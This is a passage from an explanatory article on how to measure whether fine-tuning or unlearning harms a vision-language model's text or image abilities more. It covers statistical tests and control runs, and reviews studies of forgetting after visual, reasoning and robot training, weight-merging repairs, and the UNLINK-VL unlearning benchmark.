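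Each measure suits a different kind of damage. If the change erases known facts at random, each with the same probability, the chance-corrected drop equals that probability whatever the starting score. The relative drop does too for free answers, where guessing rarely succeeds. If the change instead weakens every fact by the same amount, and the model answers correctly whenever a fact is still strong enough, the fall in log-odds is the better measure. It equals the amount of weakening if the strengths of the facts follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one. Testers rarely know which kind of damage is closer to what happened.

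The choice of scale cannot change the answer in one case, when one modality started at least as high as the other and ended at least as low, with a real difference between them at the start or the end. That modality lost more by all four measures. In the example, the ranges 95–85 and 60–48 do not overlap, so a suitable scale can make either loss look larger. The tester can say that both modalities lost accuracy, but not which lost more. A tester with a good reason to prefer one scale should choose it before seeing the results and still report the others.

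The tester can usually avoid the problem by keeping only the pairs that the original model answered correctly in both versions. Text and images then both start at 100%, and whichever ends lower has lost more on any scale. Correct answers that the model got by luck can still bias the comparison if its answers are more erratic on images than on text. If the unchanged model answered the selected questions again and scored 97% on text and 90% on images, the seven-point gap would look like a selective loss on images. The tester should therefore use these repeat scores as the baseline, and collect them with new photographs and wordings, because a model that always outputs its most probable answer gives identical answers to identical questions.

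An apparent selective loss can disappear when the test items are better matched. Shelton and Caramazza describe a patient who seemed to have a particular problem with animals, naming 55% of them correctly in a test that other researchers had used. When the items were matched for familiarity and visual complexity, the patient scored 42% on living things and 36% on non-living things.

### Floors and ceilings

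Scores near either end of the scale can hide a loss. On questions with four options, a model that starts at 30% on images can fall only five points before it reaches the 25% expected from guessing, so a severe loss of visual ability may look mild. The invented people in Kwon and colleagues' study are an extreme case, because they were barely learned to begin with.

When scores are near the top of the scale, the questions may be too easy to reveal damage. Shelton and Caramazza report a patient, D.H.Y., who could name 2 of 47 objects by sight and 44 of 47 by touch. She did very well on several tests of whether she understood what she saw, which suggested that only naming was impaired, but those tests were too easy to detect her problem. On tasks that required finer knowledge, such as deciding from pictures which animals are edible, or which two of a lightswitch, a lightbulb and a traffic light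 belong together, she scored between 50% and 88%, well below normal. She performed normally on the same tasks without pictures.

If a VLM scores 99% on text both before and after a change, a tester can compare the probability it assigns to the correct answer. That probability may fall from 0.99 to 0.60 without changing the model's answer on a multiple-choice test. The same fall is more likely to change a free answer. Log-odds are infinite at scores of 0% and 100%, so testers commonly add half an item to both the correct and the incorrect count.

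### Testing the difference between two drops

Take another invented example, with 200 matched pairs. Each pair covers one fact, and the model answers both versions before and after fine-tuning.

| Version | Correct before | Correct after | Lost | Gained | Net drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 170 (85%) | 162 (81%) | 16 | 8 | 4 points |
| Image | 150 (75%) | 132 (66%) | 30 | 12 | 9 points |

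McNemar's test checks for a change within one modality. It ignores the items on which the result stayed the same, and asks whether the model lost more items than it gained, beyond what chance would explain. With $L$ items lost and $G$ gained,

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(L-G)^2}{L+G}.$$

For images this gives $18^2/42 = 7.71$, with p ≈ 0.005. For text it gives $8^2/24 = 2.67$, with p ≈ 0.10. With so few changed items, an exact version based on coin-flip probabilities is safer, and it gives p ≈ 0.15 for text.

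A significant drop in image accuracy after fine-tuning, without a significant drop in text accuracy, does not show that the loss is selective. One p-value can fall just below the threshold and the other just above it when the two losses are practically the same. Neuropsychologists had this problem with patients who scored slightly below the normal range on one task and slightly inside it on another. Davies reports that John Crawford and colleagues proposed requiring a significant difference between the two scores themselves. For a VLM before and after a change, this means testing whether the drops in image and text accuracy differ significantly from each other.

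For each fact $i$, count a loss as 1, a gain as −1 and no change as 0, and let $d_i$ be the image value minus the text value. The average $\bar d$ is 9 − 4 = 5 points. The margin of error depends on how often both versions of a fact changed together. Suppose that for 50 facts only one version changed, and that for one fact the text version was lost while the image version was gained. The squares of the $d_i$ then add up to 50 + 4 = 54, since any fact whose two versions moved in the same direction contributes 0. The standard error is

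$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{200}\left(\frac{54}{200} - 0.05^2\right)} \approx 0.037,$$

and the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.2 to 12.2 points. Images may have lost 12 points more than text, or 2 points less. With these data, the tester cannot call the loss selective.

A bootstrap over facts gives nearly the same interval without a formula. It draws 200 facts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the drops. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Each draw has to keep all four answers to a fact together. If the test has several questions about each subject, the bootstrap should draw subjects instead of facts, because a model that no longer recognises Taylor Swift's face will tend to fail all the picture questions about her.

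The alternative is a logistic model with a time-by-modality term:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = u_i + \beta_1\,\text{after} + \beta_2\,\text{image} + \gamma\,(\text{after} \times \text{image}).$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a correct answer, $u_i$ accounts for some facts being easier than others, and "after" and "image" are each 1 or 0. $\gamma$ is the change in log-odds for images minus the change for text, so a negative value means a larger loss for images. Without $u_i$, $\gamma$ would be −0.15 in this example.

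This logistic model works on the log-odds scale, while the bootstrap above compares losses in percentage points, so the two can disagree. If text accuracy falls from 95% to 85% and image accuracy from 60% to 48%, then with enough questions the bootstrap would show a significantly larger loss for images and the logistic model a significantly larger loss for text, and more data would not resolve the disagreement.

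### How many facts does it take?

If the true difference between the drops is 5 points, and answers change about as often as in the example, a test needs about 840 facts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 200 facts, it will miss the difference more than half the time.

Showing that an ability was spared requires evidence that any loss is small, not just a failure to find one. In the example, the drop in text accuracy was not significant, but its one-sided 95% upper limit is 8 points. A text loss almost as large as the 9 points observed for images would fit the data, so we can't conclude that fine-tuning spared text.

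To make that claim, the tester first sets a margin $\delta$, the largest loss that would still count as negligible, and then shows that the upper limit lies below it. Assuming that the true loss is zero and that 12% of text answers change in one direction or the other, as in the example, the number of facts needed for an 80% chance of success is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 0.12}{\delta^2}.$$

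The first number in the bracket sets the 95% confidence and the second the 80% chance of success. A margin of 5 points requires about 300 facts, and a margin of 2 points about 1,850. With 250 subjects, the number Liu and colleagues used, a test would need seven or eight facts per subject to reach 1,850. In practice it would need more, because facts about the same subject are not independent. Many claims that a model kept its text ability probably rest on too few questions to rule out a loss of several points.

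### What else could have caused the difference

A narrow confidence interval shows that a difference in scores is unlikely to come from the choice of questions, but not that the content of the training or the location of a lesion caused it. Hans-Lukas Teuber, the neuropsychologist who introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, suggested in a passage quoted by Davies that any lesion of the cortex large enough to produce symptoms may have a specific effect that depends on its place and a general effect that depends on its size. Control conditions measure the general effect so that testers can separate it from the specific one.

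The natural control for a lesion is a set of random lesions of equal size. If a researcher disables 20 attention heads (small units inside each layer that move information between positions in the sequence), the comparison should disable 20 randomly chosen heads in the same layers, many times over. The selective effect of the chosen heads has to be unusually large compared with the full range of effects from the random lesions. With 99 random lesions, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. One or two random lesions are not enough because, as in Plaut's network, either could by chance have hurt mainly one kind of word. It also helps to enlarge some random lesions until they cause as much total harm as the chosen one. If those also hurt images more than text, images are probably just more fragile in that model.

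The control for a fine-tuning or unlearning run is a run of equal size on neutral data. If a model is trained on 1,000 text-only questions to make it forget a person, the tester should also train a copy of the original model on 1,000 text-only questions about something unrelated, with the same learning rate and number of steps. If the unlearning run lowers general image accuracy by 9 points and the neutral run lowers it by 6, most of the loss would come from further training without images, leaving only 3 points to attribute to the unlearning. Runs with the same number of steps can still move the weights by very different distances, especially with gradient ascent, so the tester should report how far the weights moved in each run.

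A claim about a method also needs several training runs with different random seeds. The seed determines details such as the order of the training examples and the starting values of the LoRA matrices, so another seed may produce a model with a different pattern of losses. Testing one trained model on thousands of questions can measure its performance precisely, but it doesn't measure how performance varies between seeds. Adding runs improves the estimate quickly at first. The 95% interval for an average extends 4.3 standard errors either way with three runs and 2.8 with five.

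Testing many benchmarks raises the chance of a false positive. If a developer compares the text and image losses on 20 independent benchmarks at the 5% level, and the change caused no selective loss, there is a 64% chance that at least one comparison will be significant. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to 0.0025. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. A developer who mainly cares about one comparison can name it as the primary test before training starts, test it at the 5% level, and treat any significant result on the other 19 as a lead to check on new questions.

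## What does fine-tuning cost a model in language and in vision?

Developers usually build a VLM by training an existing language model on pictures and text about them, which researchers call visual instruction tuning. Testers can use the original language model as a baseline by giving it and the VLM the same text-only questions and comparing the scores. The first studies of VLMs disagreed about the extent of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities as it learns new ones.

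### The early disagreement

Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning about vision loss in *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They tested four VLMs as image classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on three sets of photographs. They asked each model to pick a label from a list and had GPT-3.5 mark the replies. Most of the VLMs did worse than their own vision encoders did without a language model. However, this comparison doesn't test the same model before and after fine-tuning, so the gap may not be a loss. A VLM may do worse than its encoder because nobody trained it to classify pictures.

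Zhai and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaVA on one set of pictures and tested it on the others. Training only the projector on photographs improved accuracy on the other sets of photographs after one pass through the data, but the model began to overfit in later passes. When they also trained the backbone with LoRA, accuracy on the other sets dropped sharply after one pass. One LLaVA model trained on the digits replied "The airplane is 8" to a picture of an aeroplane. It may still have recognised the aeroplane, although "airplane" was one of the labels in the prompt.

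In *Sight Beyond Text*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA models on 80,000 visual instructions and tested them on five text-only benchmarks. The four models trained with LoRA dropped by an average of 0.17%. Full fine-tuning did far more damage. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA lost 10.7 points on average, falling from 75.1% to 47.5% on BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and from 36.8% to 27.7% on MMLU.

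Some of the LoRA scores had little room to fall. Before visual training, the two 3-billion-parameter models scored 2.4% and 0.1% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and about 25% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing. Both scored high enough on SQuAD, a reading test, for a loss to show, and their scores fell by 1.9 and 4.1 points after LoRA training. At least one model also learned very little about pictures from LoRA training. POPE is a balanced set of yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a picture, so guessing scores 50%. On the three versions of POPE, LLaMA 2 scored between 50.4% and 50.8% after LoRA training, and between 55.4% and 65.0% after full fine-tuning. LoRA may have preserved this model's language ability partly because it changed the model so little.

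In *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning*, Srivastava, Harun and colleagues (2024) turned nine language models into vision-language models with the LLaVA-1.5 training recipe. Afterwards, five did worse on language and four did better. The losses were mostly on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where scores fell by an average of 5.3 points. On four tests of language understanding, the models improved slightly on average. LAMBADA was the only generation task in this comparison, so the apparent difference between generation and understanding is based on a single benchmark.

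Earlier instruction tuning on text seems to affect how much a model forgets more than its size does. Among the Pythia models, a family of open language models that differ mainly in size, LAMBADA scores fell by 12.0 points at 160 million parameters, 5.0 at 1 billion and 9.2 at 2.8 billion, with no steady trend. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia lost 8.1 points, while an instruction-tuned version of it gained 1.0. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that visual instructions resemble the text instructions such a model has already seen, so the second round of training disrupts it less.

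### Losses in later models

In *Locate-then-Merge*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) measured larger losses in a stronger model. They compared Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with the VLMs built on them. The scores below are percentage accuracy on text-only questions.

| Benchmark | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 after | Mistral before | Mistral after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 75.6 | 55.2 | 40.0 | 34.0 |
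| ARC-Challenge (hard science questions) | 52.0 | 42.8 | 52.2 | 48.4 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 80.2 | 74.8 | 78.0 | 76.0 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 44.6 | 42.2 | 44.8 | 43.0 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 34.2 | 32.8 | 35.4 | 31.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.0 | 73.0 | 66.4 | 73.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 78.8 | 79.2 | 81.4 | 81.2 |
| Average | 62.9 | 57.1 | 56.9 | 55.4 |

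GSM8K accounts for half of Llama 3's total loss. Mistral's average fell by only 1.5 points because a 7.2-point gain on CommonsenseQA offset part of its losses on the other six benchmarks, which averaged 2.9 points. Every score in the table is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests each benchmark had 500 questions. If so, chance could easily explain drops of one or two points, but not the 20.4-point drop on GSM8K.

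Llama 3 had large losses on both GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, but whether maths suffered most depends on the measure. On GSM8K, a maths benchmark where guessing almost never works, it lost 27% of its original score. On ARC-Challenge, most questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Llama 3 lost 34% of the part of its score above that level.

It is also uncertain whether the maths loss is specific to text. Yu and Ananiadou tested language and vision with different questions, so they could not compare results on the same problem in both forms. On GSM8K, they showed the model eight worked examples and had it write out its reasoning. Visual training may have weakened the model's ability to write long solutions, which would also hurt its performance on maths problems shown as images. Testers could check this by showing the VLM the same GSM8K problems as images before and after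 further training.

Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUDISTILL*, looked at a later stage. They took nanoVLM, a VLM with only 460 million parameters, and trained its projector and backbone for another 4,000 steps on 17 sets of visual questions and captions. The average score on three text-only benchmarks fell from 44.4% to 38.2%. Irawan and colleagues conclude that the damage is concentrated in language, but several visual scores fell as well:

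| Benchmark | Input | Before | After | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | Text only | 40.5% | 32.6% | 19.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | Text only | 32.2% | 27.9% | 13.4% |
| ARC-Easy | Text only | 60.5% | 54.0% | 10.7% |
| InfographicVQA | Infographic | 35.7% | 28.2% | 21.0% |
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | Image | 76.0% | 72.6% | 4.5% |
| DocVQA | Scanned document | 76.9% | 76.7% | 0.3% |

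The raw score on InfographicVQA had the largest relative drop. But the text-only tests have four options per question, and the model started close to the 25% expected from guessing. After correction for guessing, the text-only average fell by 32%, more than any of the visual scores in the table. Irawan and colleagues trained each version of the model only once, so part of the pattern could come from the random seed.

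Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it examples to copy, can have a similar effect. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) reports that VLMs scored lower on two text-only maths benchmarks, GSM8K and the harder MATH-500, after reinforcement learning on multimodal data. Scores fell with both the paper's own method and an earlier one.

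### Weights, data and task

Much of the disagreement goes away when we compare results for the same model and vary only which weights training can change. Tu and colleagues found that full fine-tuning lowered a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA's performance on the five text benchmarks by 5.1 points, while LoRA lowered it by 0.1. Srivastava and colleagues found that the smallest Pythia lost 7.8 points on language with full fine-tuning and 1.7 with LoRA. Training only the projector can't change text-only answers, because text doesn't pass through it.

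LoRA lowered the smallest Pythia's visual score from 5.3 to 2.4. Soft targets, which leave all the backbone weights trainable but train the model to be slightly less than certain of each correct token, did better on both language and vision. The language loss was 2.8 points, and the visual score rose to 10.6. The model can therefore forget less language and still learn more about pictures, at least at this very small size.

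The training data matter too, and not only through the number of pictures in them. In another experiment, Srivastava and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia on the parts of the LLaVA data one after another and measured its total language loss after each part:

| Training data added | Language loss so far |
|---|---|
| Captions, visual instructions and ShareGPT conversations | 0.6 points |
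| General questions about pictures | 12.2 points |
| Questions about text in pictures, and captions | 5.0 points |
| Describing and locating objects | 7.7 points |

Training on general questions about pictures caused most of the loss, possibly because the answers are usually only a word or two long. The model then recovered more than half of the loss while training on other pictures, without any text-only practice. This recovery would be unlikely if training had erased the ability. The figures come from one small model and one order of tasks, and the score is a harmonic mean, so a single bad benchmark can lower it a lot.

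Tu and colleagues found that some of their models did better on tests of truthfulness and ethics after visual training. Most of the improvement remained when they removed the pictures and trained on only the text of the same instructions. A change in language performance after visual training can therefore come mainly from the style and content of the written answers. To measure the effect of the pictures, a developer would need this text-only run as a control.

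Choosing more "language-heavy" data doesn't necessarily help. When Irawan and colleagues kept only the eight sources that depend most on reasoning and knowledge, the text-only average was 38.4%, compared with 38.2% with all 17. Every example in those eight sources still included a picture, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of adding ordinary text.

The same training can look harmless or very harmful depending on the benchmark. Llama 3 gained 0.4 points on PIQA but lost 20.4 on GSM8K. An average of many easy multiple-choice tests will usually be closer to the PIQA result.

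### Compressed pictures

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's vision even when the vision encoder is frozen. In most instruction tuning, the training loss covers only the words of the answer. If the training questions about street scenes never mention the weather, keeping information about clouds doesn't lower the loss. The backbone can then keep only the details that help it produce the training answers, and the model may later fail questions about the sky.

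Effective rank is one measure of this compression. Suppose that the internal vectors for a set of pictures form the rows of a matrix. Its singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ describe how strongly the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. In the standard definition, one first turns these values into shares and then takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

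Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one singular value makes up 97% of the total and the other three make up 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, even though the ordinary rank is still 4. A fall in effective rank during fine-tuning means that the model represents pictures mostly along fewer directions. Researchers have also limited training updates that would lower the effective rank, and they report less visual forgetting with this limit.

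Effective rank is a useful warning sign, but it can't replace a test with questions. It can fall without any loss of accuracy if the model discards differences in lighting that no one will ask about. It can also miss a real loss. Rotating all the vectors leaves the singular values, and therefore the effective rank, unchanged, but the later layers may no longer be able to use the rotated vectors.

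### Perception after reasoning training

Since 2025, developers have trained many VLMs to reason in writing before they answer. Some of this training uses only text, which is cheaper to collect than images paired with questions. Text-only training can improve a model's visual maths but still make it worse at perceiving images.

*From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on reasoning problems, some in text and some with pictures. Scores on two visual maths benchmarks rose by 10.2% and 6.0%. The score on MMStar, a general test whose questions require the picture, fell by 1.6%. MMStar has 1,500 questions, so a fall of 1.6 points would be a net loss of 24 answers, and chance could account for much of it. When the training also included examples aimed at perception, the MMStar loss disappeared. The score on RealWorldQA, a test of questions about everyday photographs, rose by 3.0% for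 this model and 3.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

*Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) ran a text-only version of the experiment on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which accepts text, images, sound and video. The model was first trained to imitate worked solutions in text, then trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question and favours the better ones. Its average score on perception benchmarks fell. A smaller round of GRPO afterwards, on video with sound, maintained perception and kept 93.5% of the gain in reasoning. Because so little extra training was enough, the text stage had probably changed how the model used visual and audio information without destroying it.

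Perception and visual reasoning appear to depend on different parts of a model's training, which would explain how one can improve while the other gets worse. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) varied the share of reasoning text in a language model's pretraining data and found that a larger share improved later visual reasoning with each of three vision encoders. In the same study, removing perception examples from visual instruction tuning caused the largest drops on general visual questions and on reading text and charts, while removing reasoning examples barely affected perception. Visual maths scores are the most likely to improve in a reasoning model, so a developer who checks only those could miss a loss in perception.

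### Visual questions after training for robot control

Training for robot control has produced the largest drops in benchmark scores. A vision-language-action model starts as a vision-language model and learns to output movements from a camera image and an instruction. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-VL-4B on four visual benchmarks before and after such training. Qwen3-VL-4B's score on POPE fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing in one ordinary visual question for every robot example did not prevent the decline.

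A POPE score of 0.04%, whether it measures accuracy or F1, points to a change in the form of the model's answers, because a model that could no longer see anything would normally score higher. If the score is accuracy, a blind model that always answered "yes" would get 50%. Some testers instead report F1, which depends on how well the model finds the objects that are present, and a model that always answers "no" gets an F1 of zero. The model may have stopped answering "yes" or "no", or started giving the same one every time. Testers could compare the probabilities of the two words directly to see whether "yes" is still more likely when the object is there.

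These results don't show that the loss is limited to vision, because Yu and colleagues ran no text-only benchmark, and a model that has stopped producing words would fail one too. Robot data may even weaken a model's use of language more than its use of images. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) points out that a demonstration contains many camera frames but only one instruction. If a robot takes 200 frames to pick up a cup, all 200 images and their movements are paired with the same sentence. The model can learn to choose its movements from the image alone, and will then ignore a new instruction in a familiar scene.

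A model can learn to control a robot without this collapse. *Actions as Language* (2025) used LoRA to train a VLM on movements written as ordinary sentences, and the VLM kept most of its ability to answer visual questions. A comparison model that used special action tokens also kept this ability when trained with LoRA. Limiting the weight changes therefore probably protected the model more than the sentences did, although the sentences produced better robot behaviour.

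Yu and colleagues protected the old abilities by keeping a frozen copy of the VLM and giving the model being trained access to the copy's internal vectors. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, average success on four simulated tasks rose from 52.5% to 58.4%. The doubled network's extra size probably doesn't explain the gain, since a single Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached only 44.8%. The frozen copy apparently contained information useful for the robot that ordinary training had made harder to use.

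### Putting the original language weights back

If visual training damages the backbone's language, the simplest repair is to put the original backbone back. Yu and Ananiadou tried this and call it a hard merge. They kept the trained encoder and projector and replaced only the language weights. This swap of a single component restores text-only performance exactly. What it does to vision shows how far the visual ability depended on changes to the backbone:

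| Visual benchmark | Llama 3 tuned | Llama 3 original | Mistral tuned | Mistral original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench, English | 81.2 | 73.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| MMBench, Chinese | 74.4 | 65.2 | 72.4 | 47.8 |
| MME | 71.2 | 64.0 | 71.0 | 53.8 |
| MMMU | 41.6 | 37.0 | 35.6 | 29.0 |
| GQA | 66.0 | 37.2 | 64.8 | 3.4 |
| ScienceQA | 54.2 | 15.2 | 55.8 | 0.0 |
| Average | 64.8 | 48.6 | 63.1 | 32.5 |

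For Llama 3, the same weight changes raised the vision score by 16.1 points and lowered the language score by 5.8. For Mistral, the gain in vision was 30.5 points and the loss in language was 1.5. The backbone of these VLMs therefore does part of the visual processing itself, as the copying experiment of Cohen and colleagues also suggested.

But the drop in the average score overstates how much visual ability the restored models lost. GQA and ScienceQA account for 70% of Llama 3's total drop and 64% of Mistral's. ScienceQA is multiple-choice, so a score of 0% again means that the model didn't give answers in the expected form. In the replies that Yu and Ananiadou print, one model's answer was that it could not see the image or the answer choices. Another's was "flamboyant cuttlefish", which was not among the options. Some of the printed questions, such as which closing is correct for a letter,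 don't seem to need a picture. GQA answers must be short and match the reference exactly, so a correct reply in a full sentence may count as wrong.

On English MMBench, the original Llama 3 weights scored 73.2%, only 8 points below the tuned weights. So the original backbone could probably use the picture vectors fairly well, although some questions may be answerable without the picture.

Some of the drop after a hard merge may also come from a mismatch between the projector and the merged weights. Developers trained the projector and the backbone together, so the projector's output fits the tuned weights. To measure this effect, a tester could freeze the original backbone, retrain the projector, and see how much of the visual score returns.

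### What the repairs reveal about the loss

Shared weights do not mean that every change helped vision and hurt language. Yu and Ananiadou also tested partial merges, which need no further training. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ stands for the original backbone weights and $\Delta$ for everything that visual training added to them, the simplest partial merge uses

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\Delta,$$

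with $\alpha$ between 0, which is the hard merge, and 1, which is the tuned VLM. For Llama 3, this recovered 74% of the average language loss and lowered the visual average by only 0.9 points. GSM8K rose from 55.2% to 66.2%, still well short of the original 75.6%. The visual average looks better than it should, because GQA fell by 6.2 points while ScienceQA improved. Even so, much of the language loss came from changes that were larger than the visual tasks needed.

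Yu and Ananiadou suggest, more specifically, that the neurons whose weights changed most carry the new visual ability, and that small changes spread over many other neurons damage language. Their method keeps the large changes and suppresses many of the small ones. It scored 61.9% on language, compared with 61.4% for simply scaling all the changes down, and both methods averaged 63.9% on vision. This half-point difference is weak support for the idea that vision and language occupy different neurons.

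Irawan and colleagues repaired their model by training it again with the original language model as a teacher. The teacher received the VLM's internal vectors for the picture and the question, and the VLM learned to match the teacher's next-word probabilities. They applied this matching only to language-heavy examples. The text-only average returned to 44.4%, its level before the extra visual training, although every training example contained a picture. The encoder stayed frozen throughout, so the drop in text-only performance and its repair both occurred in the backbone.

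The repair made the model worse at reading text in images. Its OCRBench score fell to 60.0%, from 72.6% for the version without a teacher. Half of that drop came from questions that ask for one particular item on a receipt or form, where correct answers fell from 147 to 84 out of 200. On plain printed text, they fell only from 137 to 133 out of 150. This small model could still read the letters, but the tendencies that help with ordinary language made it more likely to replace them with something plausible instead of copying them exactly. It turned the meaningless string "PEAEC" into "peace", rounded 5.04 to 5, and gave a shop's opening hours when the question asked for the date on a receipt.

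## Does a fact unlearned in text stay forgotten when the model sees a picture?

Fine-tuning usually damages language or vision by accident, while the developer is trying to add a new skill. Unlearning removes knowledge on purpose, but the removal can still affect one modality more than the other. Liu and colleagues built the UNLINK-VL benchmark to measure this. They made models unlearn the same facts with either text-only input (T) or text-image input (M), then tested every model with both. This gives four settings, T→T, T→M, M→M and M→T, where the first letter is the unlearning input and the second is the test input.

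Most of the forgetting did not carry over from text to pictures. The text-only unlearning method that caused the most forgetting cut Qwen3-VL-8B's correct answers by 41.5% when the question named the subject, but by only 14.0% when a picture showed the subject instead. Much of that 14.0% may come from unintended damage to the model's other abilities.

### How UNLINK-VL works

The 250 subjects to forget include people, landmarks, organisations, countries, films, albums and games. Liu and colleagues kept only subjects that both model families, Qwen3-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision, passed their recognition check on. They used the same check to choose another 500 related subjects, to test for unintended forgetting.

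Liu and colleagues didn't have the original training data, so they had to create new training passages from their Wikidata facts, about 13,000 for each model family. A text-only passage begins "Taylor Swift was born in West Reading, Pennsylvania." The text-image version replaces her name with "the person in the picture" and adds a photograph. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent, NPO, DPO and refusal training. As Liu and colleagues describe them, none of the four objectives includes a term that protects other knowledge.

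They ran each method with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which makes 16 altered versions of Qwen3-VL-8B. They also ran the LoRA versions on the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, and put the results for Llama-3.2-Vision-11B in an appendix. There are four test sets, each with a text-only and a text-image version of every question:

- The Forget Set has 11,906 direct questions about the 250 targets.
- The Rewrite Set has the same questions in other words.
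- The Multi-Hop Set has 3,398 questions that chain two facts. An illustrative example is "In which state is Taylor Swift's place of birth?"
- The Retain Set has 20,351 questions about the 500 other subjects.

### From text to pictures, and back

NPO with full fine-tuning caused the most forgetting in every setting. The table gives its accuracy on the Forget Set, with the relative drop in brackets.

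| Test input | Before | After text-only unlearning | After text-image unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 85.1% | 49.8% (41.5%) | 62.9% (26.1%) |
| Text-image | 82.6% | 71.0% (14.0%) | 45.2% (45.3%) |

Each kind of unlearning worked best on its own kind of question, but unlearning with pictures affected text questions far more than unlearning with text affected picture questions. This difference remains when accuracy is measured in log-odds, so the choice of scale does not explain it. Accuracy fell by 1.75 log-odds in both same-modality settings, so the two kinds of training were equally strong there. It fell by 1.21 on text questions after unlearning with pictures, and by 0.66 on picture questions after unlearning with text.

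The other methods show the same asymmetry. Across all eight combinations of method and update type, the relative drop on pictures after text-only unlearning was between 19% and 34% of the drop on text. After unlearning with pictures, the relative drop on text was between 58% and 66% of the drop on pictures. The larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, behaved much like the smaller one, losing 24.4% of its correct answers on text and 8.3% on pictures after text-only NPO with LoRA.

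After text-only NPO with full fine-tuning, rewording the text questions undid about a fifth of the forgetting, while replacing the name with a picture undid about two-thirds. Accuracy on the reworded questions fell from 82.0% to 55.6%, a relative drop of 32.2%. Answers to chained questions were hard to suppress even in text, where accuracy fell from 69.7% to 53.1%. On the picture versions, it fell only from 66.9% to 61.8%.

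The Taylor Swift example follows the same pattern. After text-only unlearning, five of the eight models still answered West Reading or neighbouring Reading when shown her photograph. After text-image unlearning, none of the eight gave either place, whether the question used her name or her photograph. Many of the failures were refusals.

Liu and colleagues do not test why the transfer is lopsided. One possible reason is that text and picture questions take different routes through the backbone. In the copying experiment of Cohen and colleagues, the identity of a pictured subject reached the rest of the sequence only late in the backbone. Text-only unlearning might mostly change how early layers process the subject's name, a step that picture questions skip. Unlearning from pictures would have to change later layers, which text questions also use. Nobody has shown that this happens in Qwen3-VL.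 The training also differs in that text-only unlearning cannot change the encoder or projector, because text-only input never reaches them.

### Did the models forget the targets, or a bit of everything?

A drop on picture questions about Taylor Swift counts as transferred forgetting only if it is larger than the drop on picture questions about other subjects. The next table compares the two drops for every method, in percentage points. "Others" are the 500 subjects the models should still answer questions about.

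| Method | T→M, targets | T→M, others | M→T, targets | M→T, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, full | 8.4 | 17.0 | 18.3 | 17.3 |
| Gradient ascent, LoRA | 3.6 | 8.0 | 11.6 | 8.6 |
| DPO, full | 6.8 | 7.9 | 16.7 | 8.5 |
| DPO, LoRA | 3.0 | 2.1 | 10.5 | 3.1 |
| NPO, full | 11.6 | 11.9 | 22.2 | 12.5 |
| NPO, LoRA | 7.2 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 5.7 |
| Refusal training, full | 10.0 | 9.1 | 20.8 | 9.9 |
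| Refusal training, LoRA | 5.8 | 3.2 | 14.3 | 4.0 |

After text-only NPO with full fine-tuning, picture accuracy fell by 11.6 points for the targets and 11.9 points for everyone else. The model had become worse at picture questions in general, with no sign that it had specifically forgotten Taylor Swift. In four of the eight rows, accuracy fell less for the targets than for the others. In the best row, refusal training with LoRA, it fell only 2.6 points more for the targets than for the others.

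The same NPO run was selective in text, where the targets lost 35.3 points and the others 14.9. Most of the collateral damage therefore carried over to pictures, but almost none of the targeted forgetting did. In transfer from pictures to text, the targets lost more than the others in every row, by 7 to 11 points for all methods except gradient ascent. Relative drops understate how uneven the transfer is between the two directions, because they include damage unrelated to the targets.

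The 500 other subjects are related to the targets, so some of their losses could be forgetting that spread from one singer to another. A training run of equal size on neutral text would help separate this from general damage, but Liu and colleagues report no such run. The differences of one or two points may also be chance. The Forget Set has only about 48 questions per subject, whose answers tend to change together, and the tables give one figure per method, with no range over random seeds.

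### Ten benchmarks, nearly all with pictures

Liu and colleagues conclude that unlearning largely preserved the models' general abilities. They tested this on ten benchmarks, including MMBench, OCRBench, MathVista and POPE, but all ten are mainly for models that take images, and none is a dedicated language test like GSM8K or MMLU. A model could lose much of its ability to solve written maths problems, as Llama 3 did on GSM8K after visual training, without any change in these scores.

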